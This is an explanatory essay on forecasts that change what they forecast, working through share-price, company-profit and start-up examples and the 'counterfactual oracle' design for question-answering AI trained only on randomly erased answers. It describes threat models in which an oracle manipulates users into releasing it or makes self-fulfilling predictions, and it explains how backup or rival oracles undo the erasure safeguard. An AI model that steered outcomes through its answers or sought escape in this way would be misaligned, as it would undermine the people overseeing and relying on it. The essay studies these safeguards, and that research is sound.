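# Whether a forecast of what would have happened without the forecast helps anyone decide

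## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and what makes one useful

A counterfactual forecast is a forecast of what would happen in a specified world other than the actual one. Forecasters use it because people who read an ordinary forecast often act on it and change the outcome. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting the outcome in a world where nobody reads the forecast, since nobody there can react to it.

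The remedy raises a puzzle. Suppose a company's finance director asks a reliable source what the company's shares would cost in a month if she never read the answer. The answer is £75, and she reads it. The forecast assumed she wouldn't, so the shares may end the month at some other price. Can she infer anything from the £75 about the actual price, and should it change what she does? The same puzzle arises with question-answering AI systems and in medicine, bank supervision and epidemic modelling, and researchers disagree about the answer.

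### Four forecasts of one share price

The director can use company cash to buy back the company's own shares, which pushes the price up. Say that the price will be £70 if she buys nothing, and that each £1 million of purchases adds £1. She buys more when the forecast is worse: half a million pounds' worth for every pound by which the forecast falls short of £100. A forecast of *p* pounds then leads to a price of

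R(*p*) = 70 + (100 − *p*)/2.

R is a *reaction function*, a rule that gives the outcome of announcing each possible forecast. After a forecast of £100 she buys nothing and the price is £70. After a forecast of £70 she spends £15 million and the price is £85. In a month when she reads no forecast, she spends her usual £5 million.

The director's source could give her any of four forecasts. She asked for the one that describes the *erasure world*, where an event called *erasure* hides the forecast so that nobody reads or acts on it. Erasure is usually random and rare, and some AI researchers propose using it to train question-answering systems. People in the erasure world still act on whatever else they know. The director spends her usual £5 million there, and the forecast is £75.

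A forecast of the *no-action world* gives the outcome if the decision-maker does not take the action under consideration, whether or not anyone reads a forecast. Here that means no purchases, and the forecast is £70. This world is easily confused with the erasure world, which removes only the actions that the forecast would have prompted and keeps those people would have taken anyway. For example, a doctor who never sees a computer's risk score still examines the patient and may still treat her, so the patient's risk with the score hidden can be much lower than her risk without treatment.

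A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still correct after it is announced. The source has to find a *p* for which R(*p*) = *p*, which mathematicians call a fixed point of R. Here the fixed point is £80, because the director spends £10 million on reading that forecast, and that spending brings the price to £80.

An *action-conditional forecast* gives an outcome for each action the decision-maker could take, such as £70 if she buys nothing, £75 if she spends £5 million, and £90 if she spends £20 million.

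After reading the £75 forecast, she follows her rule and spends £12.5 million, and the shares end the month at £82.50. That is the price in the *actual world*, where someone has read the forecast and responded. The forecast was correct for the erasure world, but it is £7.50 below the actual price.

### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that would alter the outcome. He thought only forecasts about society had this problem.

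*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named the best-known case, in which a false definition of a situation leads to behaviour that makes it come true. In Merton's parable, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency prompts depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank within two days. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit predictions do not affect. In a footnote he added the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people depart from what they would have done had nobody made it. His descriptions of both kinds of prophecy thus already include the erasure world. The bank's failure seems to confirm the rumour, but Merton answers that the bank was solvent and would have survived for many years without it.

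The reply to Morgenstern came in two papers in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices. They distinguished private predictions, which nobody outside hears, from public ones, which can change events, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

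The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Rescale the outcome so that it lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because the outcome stays between 0 and 1, R(*p*) − *p* is zero or more when *p* is 0, and zero or less when *p* is 1. Since it is continuous, it must equal zero at some *p* in that range, and there R(*p*) = *p*. Simon makes the same argument with a drawing. A pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

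The 1954 result depends heavily on continuous reactions. If the director instead spends £20 million whenever the forecast is below £80 and nothing otherwise, every forecast below £80 leads to a price of £90 and every other forecast to a price of £70, so no forecast comes true. Critics such as Henshel (1995), cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), argue that the assumption of continuous reactions misdescribes social life and that the result rarely applies. This criticism is strong wherever people act on thresholds, as lenders, regulators and doctors often do.

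Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster also needs to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe her, because the correct forecast depends on their degree of belief. If the director trusted her source less and bought half as much at every figure, the self-consistent forecast would drop from £80 to £76. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Palacio-Vera also cites Rothschild's 1964 work on a model of farm prices, in which the market reaches equilibrium only if the public forecast is perfect, so even a small error prevents this. In the model of an economy under uncertainty in Jordan's (1980) *On the predictability of economic events*, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

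An action-conditional forecast avoids the search for a fixed point. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. If distancing always prevents the infections, and its absence always brings them, no single probability can be correct. The pair "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. They also prove that, if one knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if, given the action, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. The director's schedule meets this condition as long as she alone reads it. If other traders also read it and bought shares because of it, the prices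 in it would no longer hold.

The modern name for this is *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought it into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where a model's predictions about many individuals change the data on which its developers later judge it. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, if the forecaster is paid according to a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only an honest report earns the highest expected score.

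A 1954 proof showed that a correct public forecast exists but left open how to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) supplies an efficient method that works even where reactions to the forecast jump. The method produces calibrated forecasts, which match outcomes on average, and it randomises them if necessary. The director with the crude rule shows how weak the mildest form of calibration can be. If a source tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasts of £79 and £81, the resulting prices will be £90 and £70. Forecast and price both average £80, but the source is wrong by £11 every time. Perdomo's method can meet far stricter tests than equal averages, but he proves that even a forecaster who passes all of them may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. If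 she always announces 50 per cent, she is perfectly calibrated but predicts no better than a coin toss, even though she would have been right every time had she announced 100 per cent.

### Truth and usefulness

So whether a forecast is true of the actual world is a separate question from whether it improves somebody's choice. Work on performative prediction distinguishes accuracy from influence. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says accuracy can be "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to move the world towards some outcome. The argument over counterfactual forecasts needs a slightly different distinction, because someone reading such a forecast may want to influence the world only through her own decision.

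Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers the proposal to ask an AI system how likely an event is on the assumption that nobody learns the answer. The person who asks knows that this assumption will be false once she reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, Heitzig concludes, the answer "describes the wrong world". This objection to the answer's truth is correct, and the director's missing £7.50 is an example of the problem, but it does not follow that the answer is useless to the person who asked.

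Decision theorists measure usefulness by the *value of information*, the expected gain from choosing after seeing a signal rather than before:

E[ max over *a* of E(U | *a*, signal) ] − max over *a* of E(U | *a*).

Here *a* is an action, U is how well things turn out for the person deciding, and E is an average over whatever she is unsure of. The term before the minus sign is what she can expect if she sees the signal and then takes the best action given what it shows. The term after it is what she can expect from the best single action chosen without seeing the signal. If no possible signal would change her choice, the two terms are equal and the value is zero. The formula only requires the signal to vary with something that matters to the choice, not to be a true description of the actual world.

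To see this at work, give the director a new problem. A lender will grant terms worth £50 million to the company if the shares stand at £90 or more at the end of the month. Before any purchases the shares are worth either £70 (call the company weak) or £90 (strong), and she thinks the two equally likely. She can spend £20 million on shares, which adds £20 to the price, or spend nothing. Count the money she spends as gone. The company's net gain, in millions of pounds, is then:

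| | Weak | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend £20 million | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Spend nothing | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Without a forecast, she spends the £20 million and expects to gain £30 million. She also spends it in the erasure world, so the price there is £90 if the company is weak and £110 if it is strong. Suppose she now reads a forecast of the price in the erasure world. If the forecast is £90, she concludes that the company is weak and spends the money, and the price is £90 as forecast. If the forecast is £110, she concludes that the company is strong and keeps the money, and the price is £90, which is £20 below the forecast. Her expected gain rises to £40 million, the average of £30 million and £50 million, so the forecast is worth £10 million to her.

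All of that £10 million comes from the forecast that turns out false. When the forecast is £90 and comes true, she does what she would have done anyway, so she gains nothing from reading it. In general, a reader can profit from a forecast of the erasure world only by acting differently than she does there, and if her action affects the quantity in the forecast, acting differently will usually make the forecast wrong.

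A forecast of the no-action world would be £70 or £90. It separates the weak company from the strong one equally well and is also worth £10 million, but here the £70 figure proves false, because she buys on reading it. An action-conditional schedule is worth the same and is true in both cases. A self-consistent forecast is not always available. If the company is strong and she responds to each figure as before, a forecast of £110 leads her to hold back, which gives a price of £90, while a forecast of £90 leads her to spend, which gives a price of £110.

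A forecast of the erasure world can also be worth nothing. Suppose that if the director had read no forecast, a deputy who already knew the state of the company would have decided for her, spending the money if the company was weak and keeping it if it was strong. The erasure price would be £90 either way, so she would learn nothing from it. The no-action forecast would still be £70 or £90 and would still be worth £10 million. The more competently people would act without the forecast, the less of the underlying trouble a forecast of the erasure world may show.

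The formula applies only if reading the signal changes nothing except the reader's choice. The signal's value can then never be negative, because she can always ignore it. If the lender also reads the forecast and changes his terms, each of her actions has different consequences, and she may end up worse off than if nobody had asked for the forecast.

### Whether deciding needs counterfactuals at all

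There is a more sweeping objection to the whole enterprise. Hoyer (2006), in *The meaning of counterfactuals*, put it to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose book on causality had called the computing of counterfactual expectations typical of almost every decision. Hoyer, of the University of Helsinki, replied that somebody deciding what to do wants just one thing, which he wrote as

P(future | do(action), see(context)).

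This is the probability of what will happen if she takes a certain action, given what she has observed. The "do" marks an action that she imposes rather than one she sees happen. The expression contains no counterfactual. Hoyer illustrated this by reworking an example of Pearl's. Pearl had asked what demand for a product would be at a new price, given the current price, and had treated the question as counterfactual. Hoyer added tomorrow's price and demand to the model as separate variables, so that one can ask what demand will be tomorrow if one sets tomorrow's price after seeing today's. The answer is the same number, but the question is now an ordinary one about the effect of an action.

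Pearl replied in the comments that November with a defence based on notation. In a model without dates, P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) means the probability of *y* given that one does *x* and *later* observes *z*. If *x* is taking a drug and *z* is having a fever, it is the chance of recovery among patients who took the drug and had a fever afterwards. But a doctor whose patient already has a fever wants to know the chance of recovery if she gives the drug now. Pearl writes that as the counterfactual expression P(*y*ₓ | *z*), where *y*ₓ is the outcome under *x*. The two quantities are equal whenever the action has no effect on the observation, and Pearl conceded that the confusion disappears once the variables in the model are ordered by time.

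He did not change his position on blame. If a drug kills a patient with a rare allergy, the family's claim to compensation depends on whether the patient would have lived without it, even if selling the drug was sensible. But that concerns what someone owes after the event. The two men had little left to disagree about when it came to choosing beforehand, and according to a later entry on the same blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), one class of causal models yields the average effects of all possible actions "while invoking no counterfactuals whatsoever".

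Hoyer's argument is a reason to doubt that a forecast of the erasure world answers the director's question. She needs to know both the price if she spends £20 million and the price if she does not. The £110 matches the first, because she spends £20 million in the erasure world, but it does not give her the second. But his formula also allows for context, and the £110 can be part of it. She sees it before she acts, and nothing she does now can alter it, since it depends on what she would have spent in the erasure world. It therefore passes Pearl's test for what she can condition on. To work out from the £110 that the shares are worth £90 before any purchases, though, she has to know that she would have spent £20 million in the erasure world.

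## A company's profit predicted by an oracle whose answer may be erased

The finance director had a source she could trust to describe the erasure world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train such a source. They define an *oracle* as an AI system that can only answer questions. Its answers can still affect the world, and they feared that a very capable oracle might persuade its users to release it. As a precaution, they assume that at least one possible answer would do this and would earn the oracle the highest possible reward. Any oracle that maximises its reward would then give that answer.

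Forecasts about companies raise a milder form of the problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives an example in which a respected system predicts a company's bankruptcy and so causes it, as the rumour did at Merton's bank. A system rewarded for being right has an incentive to make such predictions.

### Reward only for answers that nobody reads

If the operators always switched the oracle off before anyone saw its answer, it would have nothing to gain from manipulating people. It would also have nothing to gain from being right, so its answers would be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward for accuracy, but only when chance has hidden its answer from everybody. Each question goes through these steps:

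1. The users ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. A random draw decides whether the erasure event, E, occurs. Its probability is small.
3. If E does not occur, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do the users read the answer.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and gives the oracle a reward that depends on how close the answer was.

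The size of the reward in step 4 comes from a proper scoring rule, which favours honest answers. The simplest such rule is −(F − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. The oracle's expected reward is then

−P(E) × [ Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − *o*)² ].

An E before a bracket stands for an average, and an E on its own is the erasure event. So E(F | E) is the average of F when erasure occurs, and Var(F | E) measures how widely F varies in that case. Nobody reads an erased answer, so *o* cannot influence either quantity. The oracle's answer therefore affects the reward only through the gap between E(F | E) and *o*, and the reward is highest when *o* = E(F | E). The rarity of erasure doesn't change the best answer, because it shrinks every possible reward by the same factor.

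Until someone reads it, E(F | E) is an ordinary conditional forecast, like a forecast of the wheat price if the harvest fails. Erasure might still happen, and when it does, the outcome shows how good the forecast was. Because erasure is random, the erased questions are a fair sample of all the questions, as untreated patients are of all the patients in a randomised trial. The forecast becomes counterfactual only when a user reads it, because erasure has then not happened. Heitzig's objection that it describes the wrong world applies from then on.

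*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design as a form of ordinary machine learning. Developers normally train a system on labelled data before putting it to use. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the data become less relevant as conditions change, and that the system may have picked up correlations that do not hold in use. Drawing the training cases at random from live questions reduces both problems. But Dai rejects the claim that the oracle is "both safe and useful", partly because other problems of machine learning remain. For example, an oracle might answer on the assumption that somebody outside our world will one day tamper with its training signal.

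The design is also slow, because the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, learning from 500 erased answers takes about 50,000 questions. The quality of the answers people read also depends on how well the erased ones are scored. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, and the answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment when erasure occurs. An oracle of this kind therefore cannot compare actions for a decision-maker unless someone sometimes takes each action when the answer is erased.

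### Two worlds in one diagram

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent the design with a *twin network*, a diagram of cause and effect that contains two copies of the world with the same background causes. In outline, with arrows running from causes to effects:

```
            background causes
             |             |
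             v             v
     actual outcome    outcome if nobody reads
             ^             |
             |             v
           answer ------> reward
```

The oracle gains nothing by changing the actual outcome, because no arrow runs from that outcome to the reward. It also cannot change what would happen if nobody read the answer, since no arrow runs from the answer to that outcome. A forecast of the unread outcome is still evidence about the actual one, because the same background causes shape both. For a company, these would include its products, debts and staff. How good the evidence is depends on how the answer affects the actual outcome.

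The twin network describes what the oracle optimises, and *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes how it is trained. A biased coin puts the system into either "read mode", where the reward is always zero, or "reward mode", where nobody reads the answer. In the causal diagram, read mode removes the arrows into the reward, and reward mode removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore doesn't have both a motive and a means to influence events in either mode.

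The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) never erases a real answer. It uses an internal model, which Holtman calls the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. It picks the answer that would score best there and shows it to real people. But the system then has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests learning instead from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them nothing about the present one.

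Holtman also points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. If the oracle forecasts a factory fire and the owner prevents it by repairing the wiring, the forecast was useful even though it turned out to be false.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 fictional companies. If erasure hides the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read the forecast, investors and customers respond, and the company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Writing *b* for the profit under erasure (the baseline) and *p* for the forecast, the reaction function is

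R(*p*) = 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's number as input, forecast that company's profit, and learned only from rounds in which the forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the rounds where the public read the forecast.

Company 20 has a baseline of 6. The trained oracle forecasts 6, people read it, and the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would satisfy *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 10.5. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, but announcing it would push the profit much further from its baseline than announcing 6 does.

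Once the trained oracle forecasts *b* for every company, the rule makes the actual profit 1.3*b*, so each forecast is too low by 0.3*b* and its squared error is 0.09*b*². The average of *b*² over the 26 companies is 5,525 / 26 = 212.5. The mean squared error therefore settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1, and further training will not reduce it.

This error is harmless to somebody who knows the reaction function, because she can multiply each forecast by 1.3 to get the actual profit exactly. The corrected figure is accurate only if she doesn't publish it. If she publishes 7.8 instead of 6, the profit of company 20 rises to 8.88, and if she then publishes 8.88, it rises to 9.53. Each correction closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 10.5.

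An investor who knows nothing about the reaction function can still use the forecasts to pick the best company. Every profit rises by the same 30 per cent, so the order of the companies stays the same, and company 1, with a forecast of 25 and an actual profit of 32.5, comes first in both worlds. The forecasts are less useful if she has a fixed standard. If she invests in any company that will make at least 7, for example, she will turn down company 20 because of its forecast of 6, although it goes on to make 7.8.

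Even the order of the companies' profits is guaranteed to stay the same only if the public reads a forecast for every company. Under the rule, a company's profit rises when people read its forecast. If the investor asks only about company 20, its profit rises to 7.8, while company 19 stays at its baseline of 7. Asking about company 20 therefore moves it from below company 19 to above it.

The order can also change when forecasts affect companies' profits differently. Suppose a restaurant chain has a baseline of 8 and follows the experiment's rule, while a software firm has a baseline of 10 in a market that rivals can enter quickly. A good forecast for the software firm attracts competitors as well as investors, so its profit is 70 per cent of the baseline plus only 20 per cent of the forecast. The oracle forecasts 10 for the software firm and 8 for the restaurants. After people read both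 forecasts, the software firm makes 9 and the restaurants make 10.4, so an investor who trusts the ranking buys the less profitable company.

There is a limit to how much she can lose this way. A company's multiplier is the ratio of its actual profit to its forecast, here 0.9 for the software firm and 1.3 for the restaurants. An investor who buys the company with the highest forecast always gets at least a certain fraction of the best profit available, which is the smallest multiplier divided by the largest. Here that fraction is 69 per cent, and she actually gets 87 per cent. If all the multipliers were within 5 per cent of one another, she could lose at most about 5 per cent. So she doesn't need to know how people react to forecasts if she has reason to think they react in much the same way for all the companies.

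Armstrong and O'Rourke define a condition of this kind for a different design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose its answer from a short list of safe ones. Its users always read the answer, and its reward depends on what then happens. One of their examples is to ask which company on a list will have the best-performing shares in the coming week. They call a question *top answer preserving* if

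arg max over *o*′ of E(R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max over *o*′ of E(R(*o*′)).

Here R(*o*′) is the reward for answer *o*′ (not a reaction function), "arg max" gives the answer with the highest expected reward, and ∅ is a blank answer. The left side is the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing, and the right side is the answer that is best when it speaks. When the two sides are equal, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle. Buyers may rush to the shares it names, but those shares would have come first anyway. The worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle's answer then causes the outcome more than it describes it.

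The same test works for published profit forecasts. The 26 companies pass because the most profitable company is the same whether or not people read the forecasts. The pair of restaurants and software firm fails. An investor who will buy one company and cannot model other people's reactions needs only that the test is passed. An investor who wants the best three also needs the order to hold further down, and one who must decide how much to pay needs the actual profits.

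### How wrong the answer can become

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that the design can work without rewards. A predictor is given its past observations, with a special message marking each erasure, and always predicts the next observation as if that message had just appeared. If it also makes a prediction without the message, the gap between the two numbers indicates how far announcements can sway the outcome. For company 20, the prediction would be 6 with the message and 10.5 without it. The gap of 4.5 suggests that people react strongly, but it is much larger than the 1.8 by which the profit actually differs from a published forecast of 6.

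In a simulation from the same year, Armstrong had several kinds of oracle predict a number between −5 and 5. The outcome varied randomly around an average that depended on the announced prediction. In one turn out of ten, erasure replaced the counterfactual oracle's prediction with 0. Announcing 0 led to an average outcome of 1, so the oracle learned to predict 1. But announcing 1 led to an average outcome of 2, so readers who believed the prediction would be wrong by 1 on average.

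Armstrong compared this oracle with one that ignored its own influence and predicted the average of all past outcomes. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs, the averaging oracle settled on 4, which is self-consistent, meaning that outcomes after that announcement average 4. In the rest it got stuck at the lower limit of −5. Outcomes scatter widely after an announcement of 4, giving a mean squared error of 16. An announcement of 1 is wrong on average, but by arithmetic from Armstrong's formulas its mean squared error is only 2, half from the wrong average and half from scatter. Another self-consistent prediction, −2, would have done better than either, with a mean squared error of 1, but no run settled there.

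In an online discussion of the design, one critic objected that the oracle's predictions can become arbitrarily wrong once people read them, depending on how many readers there are and how much the predictions sway them. Someone replied that the oracle does not select answers for being self-fulfilling, so we may hope that the accidental effects are small. The reply is right about the oracle's incentives, but the size of the error depends on the readers. Under the director's crude all-or-nothing rule, for example, the forecast of £75 would be £15 too low instead of £7.50.

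To see how far this can go, vary the strength of the public's reaction to company 20. Its profit is 4.2 plus *k* times the forecast, and *k* was 0.6 in the experiment. The other rows of this table are arithmetic on the same rule:

| *k* | Oracle's forecast | Profit after people read it | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 9.6 | 42 |
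| 1.5 | 6 | 13.2 | −8.4 |

The critic is correct that the error has no upper limit, since every increase of 0.1 in *k* adds another 0.6 to the profit but leaves the forecast at 6. But the self-consistent forecast does far worse as reactions grow stronger. When *k* is 0.9, the only forecast that comes true is seven times the baseline. When *k* is 1.5, it is a loss of 8.4, and announcing it would cause that loss at a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6. When *k* is exactly 1, no self-consistent forecast exists. The counterfactual oracle's forecast is 6 throughout, and a reader who knows *k* can work out the actual profit from it in every row.

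### Why a second oracle spoils the erasure world

All of this assumes that erasure leaves people without a forecast. Suppose that whenever erasure hides the oracle's answer, the users put the same question to a backup oracle of the same design. If erasure hides the backup's answer too, company 20 makes 6, so the backup learns to forecast 6. When the users read that forecast, the profit is 7.8. The profit is therefore 7.8 in nearly all of the main oracle's training cases, and it learns to forecast about 7.8. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, the users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the average when erasure hides both answers, but the main oracle gives them E(F | E₁). They therefore warn users never to ask another oracle a question whose answer was erased, and Holtman warns of the same difficulty in his version.

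A second backup would raise the main oracle's forecast to about 8.88, and each additional one would bring it closer to 10.5. Someone who doesn't know how many backups there are can no longer multiply by 1.3, because a forecast of 7.8 might mean a baseline of 7.8 or 6. She can still rank the companies, as long as each has the same number of backups.

Users may break the rule without noticing. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to rephrase any question whose answer was erased. Answers to related questions can also reveal the erased one.

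Rubi and Johannes then imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast for a world where nobody sees that forecast but everybody sees the other company's. They argue that the two oracles can only converge on a self-consistent forecast. The rule for company 20 supports this. If the oracles forecast *p* and *q*, then *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*q* and *q* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, and the only solution is 10.5 for both. If separate random draws hide each forecast one time in ten, the solution is about 9.5. If *k* is 1.5 instead of 0.6, forecasts that start at 6 rise to 13.2, then to 24, and keep growing.

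A forecast of 10.5 is true when users read it, but they no longer learn the baseline, and the danger that the design was meant to remove has returned. The interaction between the oracles determines which forecast comes true when several are self-consistent, such as −2 and 4 in Armstrong's simulation.

A single random draw that hid all the forecasts at once would solve the problem for company 20, and both oracles would forecast 6 again. Every laboratory with an oracle would have to take part. Rubi and Johannes consider the more drastic remedy of asking about a world where oracles cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle for that, because no random draw can bring about such a world and show what happens there. That world would also be so unlike ours that only some answers would be useful. They suggest, for example, that asking about it might still yield good research on AI safety,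 but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

They also suggest replacing the hidden forecast with the output of a much simpler predictor that always gives the same probabilities. People in the erasure world would then have a forecast to read and less reason to look for another oracle, but the oracle's answer would depend on the substitute. Armstrong's simulation already used a similar substitute by publishing a 0. If it had published −1, his oracle would have learned to predict 0 instead of 1.

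## A founder asks for her start-up's chance of success

Heitzig, who works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tells of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.4. If it announces a probability *p*, the chance becomes

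g(*p*) = *p* − (25/36)(3*p* + 1)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9).

The formula does not come from data. Heitzig chose it so that an announcement of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 comes true exactly. Most other announcements do not:

| Oracle announces | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

An oracle trained by erasure would announce 0.4, the chance of success if nobody hears a forecast. Investors and staff who hear no forecast behave as they would if the oracle had announced about 0.49, so hearing 0.4 discourages them and the chance falls to 0.31. If the oracle then announces 0.31, the chance falls to 0.23. Further corrections lower it to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, approaching 0.1.

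Suppose the founder must put in £350,000 of her own money to carry on, and will receive £1 million if the company succeeds. She should then carry on only if the chance of success is above 0.35. This chance, like all the figures so far, assumes that she does carry on. At the forecast chance of 0.4, she would expect to gain £50,000. At 0.31, the actual chance once everyone has read the forecast, she should expect to lose roughly £40,000. The forecast is correct for the erasure world, but if she treats it as her actual chance, she will carry on when she should stop.

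Her mistake illustrates Heitzig's objection that such a forecast describes the wrong world. He also argues that the forecast's premise was false even before she read the answer, because she knew when she asked that she would read it. That argument holds for a system that merely imagines its answer has been deleted, but not for the erasure design, where chance might really have hidden the answer from her.

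### Whom the objection answers

Heitzig attributes the advice to ask only counterfactual questions to two papers by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The main proposals in both papers differ from the advice Heitzig attacks.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want to block an AI system's proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm. Since nobody knows which theory of the world is true, they weight each theory by how well it fits the data. They then pick the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. If the true theory is among the candidates and there are enough independent data, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. Each theory predicts how likely harm is if the system takes the proposed action. This action-conditional forecast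 does not assume that anyone ignores it.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual questions and cites the erasure design as an inspiration. But in training, the system would have to estimate how probable an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of *q*. In the founder's case, each answer would be g(*q*), one point of the reaction function. If the oracle then announces 0.4, the premise "if you were to output 0.4" is true, and the answer to that question, 0.31, is the one she needs.

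The objection fits a proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) better. The proposal is to have a model simulate a world in which nobody ever sees its predictions, so that it does not deliberately use its influence. The paper gives a different reason for pessimism about this, which is that other powerful AI systems would still exist in the simulated world and would pass on the influence indirectly, much as the backup oracles did for company 20.

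### What the founder can infer from 0.4

A founder who knows g can put 0.4 into it, get 0.31 and close the company. But if she knew g, she would hardly need an oracle, since g already gives the chance of success after any announcement. A real founder is more likely to know roughly how people react to forecasts but not how good her company is.

Suppose she has learned from other start-ups that a published forecast cuts the chance of success to three-quarters of the baseline. She thinks her own baseline is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If the forecast is 0.4, she works out that her actual chance is 0.30 and stops. If it is 0.6, her actual chance is 0.45, so she carries on and expects to gain £100,000. Averaged over the two cases, her expected gain is £50,000. If the oracle published the forecast and she did not read it, her best plan would be to carry on, with an average chance of 0.375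 and an expected gain of £25,000. Reading the forecast is therefore worth £25,000 to her. A founder who takes the forecast at face value would carry on in both cases, so reading it is worth nothing to her.

If the oracle had published nothing, the founder's average chance of success would have been 0.5 and her expected gain £150,000, which is more than she can expect with the forecast. The forecast improves her choice, but its effect on the investors costs her more than the better choice brings in.

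To use the baseline this way, she has to know how other people react, which may be hard to find out. Heitzig lists this among his open questions, because people see only the outcome that follows the oracle's actual answer, not what other answers would have led to. A single start-up supplies one observation. An investor who has followed hundreds of published forecasts could estimate a rule like the three-quarters one, but only if new companies resemble the old ones.

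### Three forecasts that would come true

Heitzig would instead ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer. The oracle then looks for a self-consistent forecast and finds three, at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Near 0.1 and 0.9, the resulting chance changes by less than the announced chance does (the slope of g is about 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.79 at 0.9), so repeated corrections bring a slightly wrong forecast back. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so repeated corrections push a slightly wrong forecast further away. An oracle that starts at 0.79 and keeps correcting its forecast ends near 0.1, and one that starts at 0.81 ends near 0.9.

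Asking for a forecast that comes true does not settle which of the three to announce, although the choice largely determines whether the company survives. Rewarding accuracy does not settle it either. Under a squared-error score, the average penalty is 0.16 for announcing 0.8, and 0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9. A system free to announce any probability would do better with 0 or 1. Neither comes true exactly, but they lead to chances of 0.05 and 0.95, so the average penalty is only 0.05 for each. In both comparisons, the forecast that makes failure likely gets the same penalty as the one that makes success likely, so a slight preference that the system happened to pick up in training could decide the company's fate.

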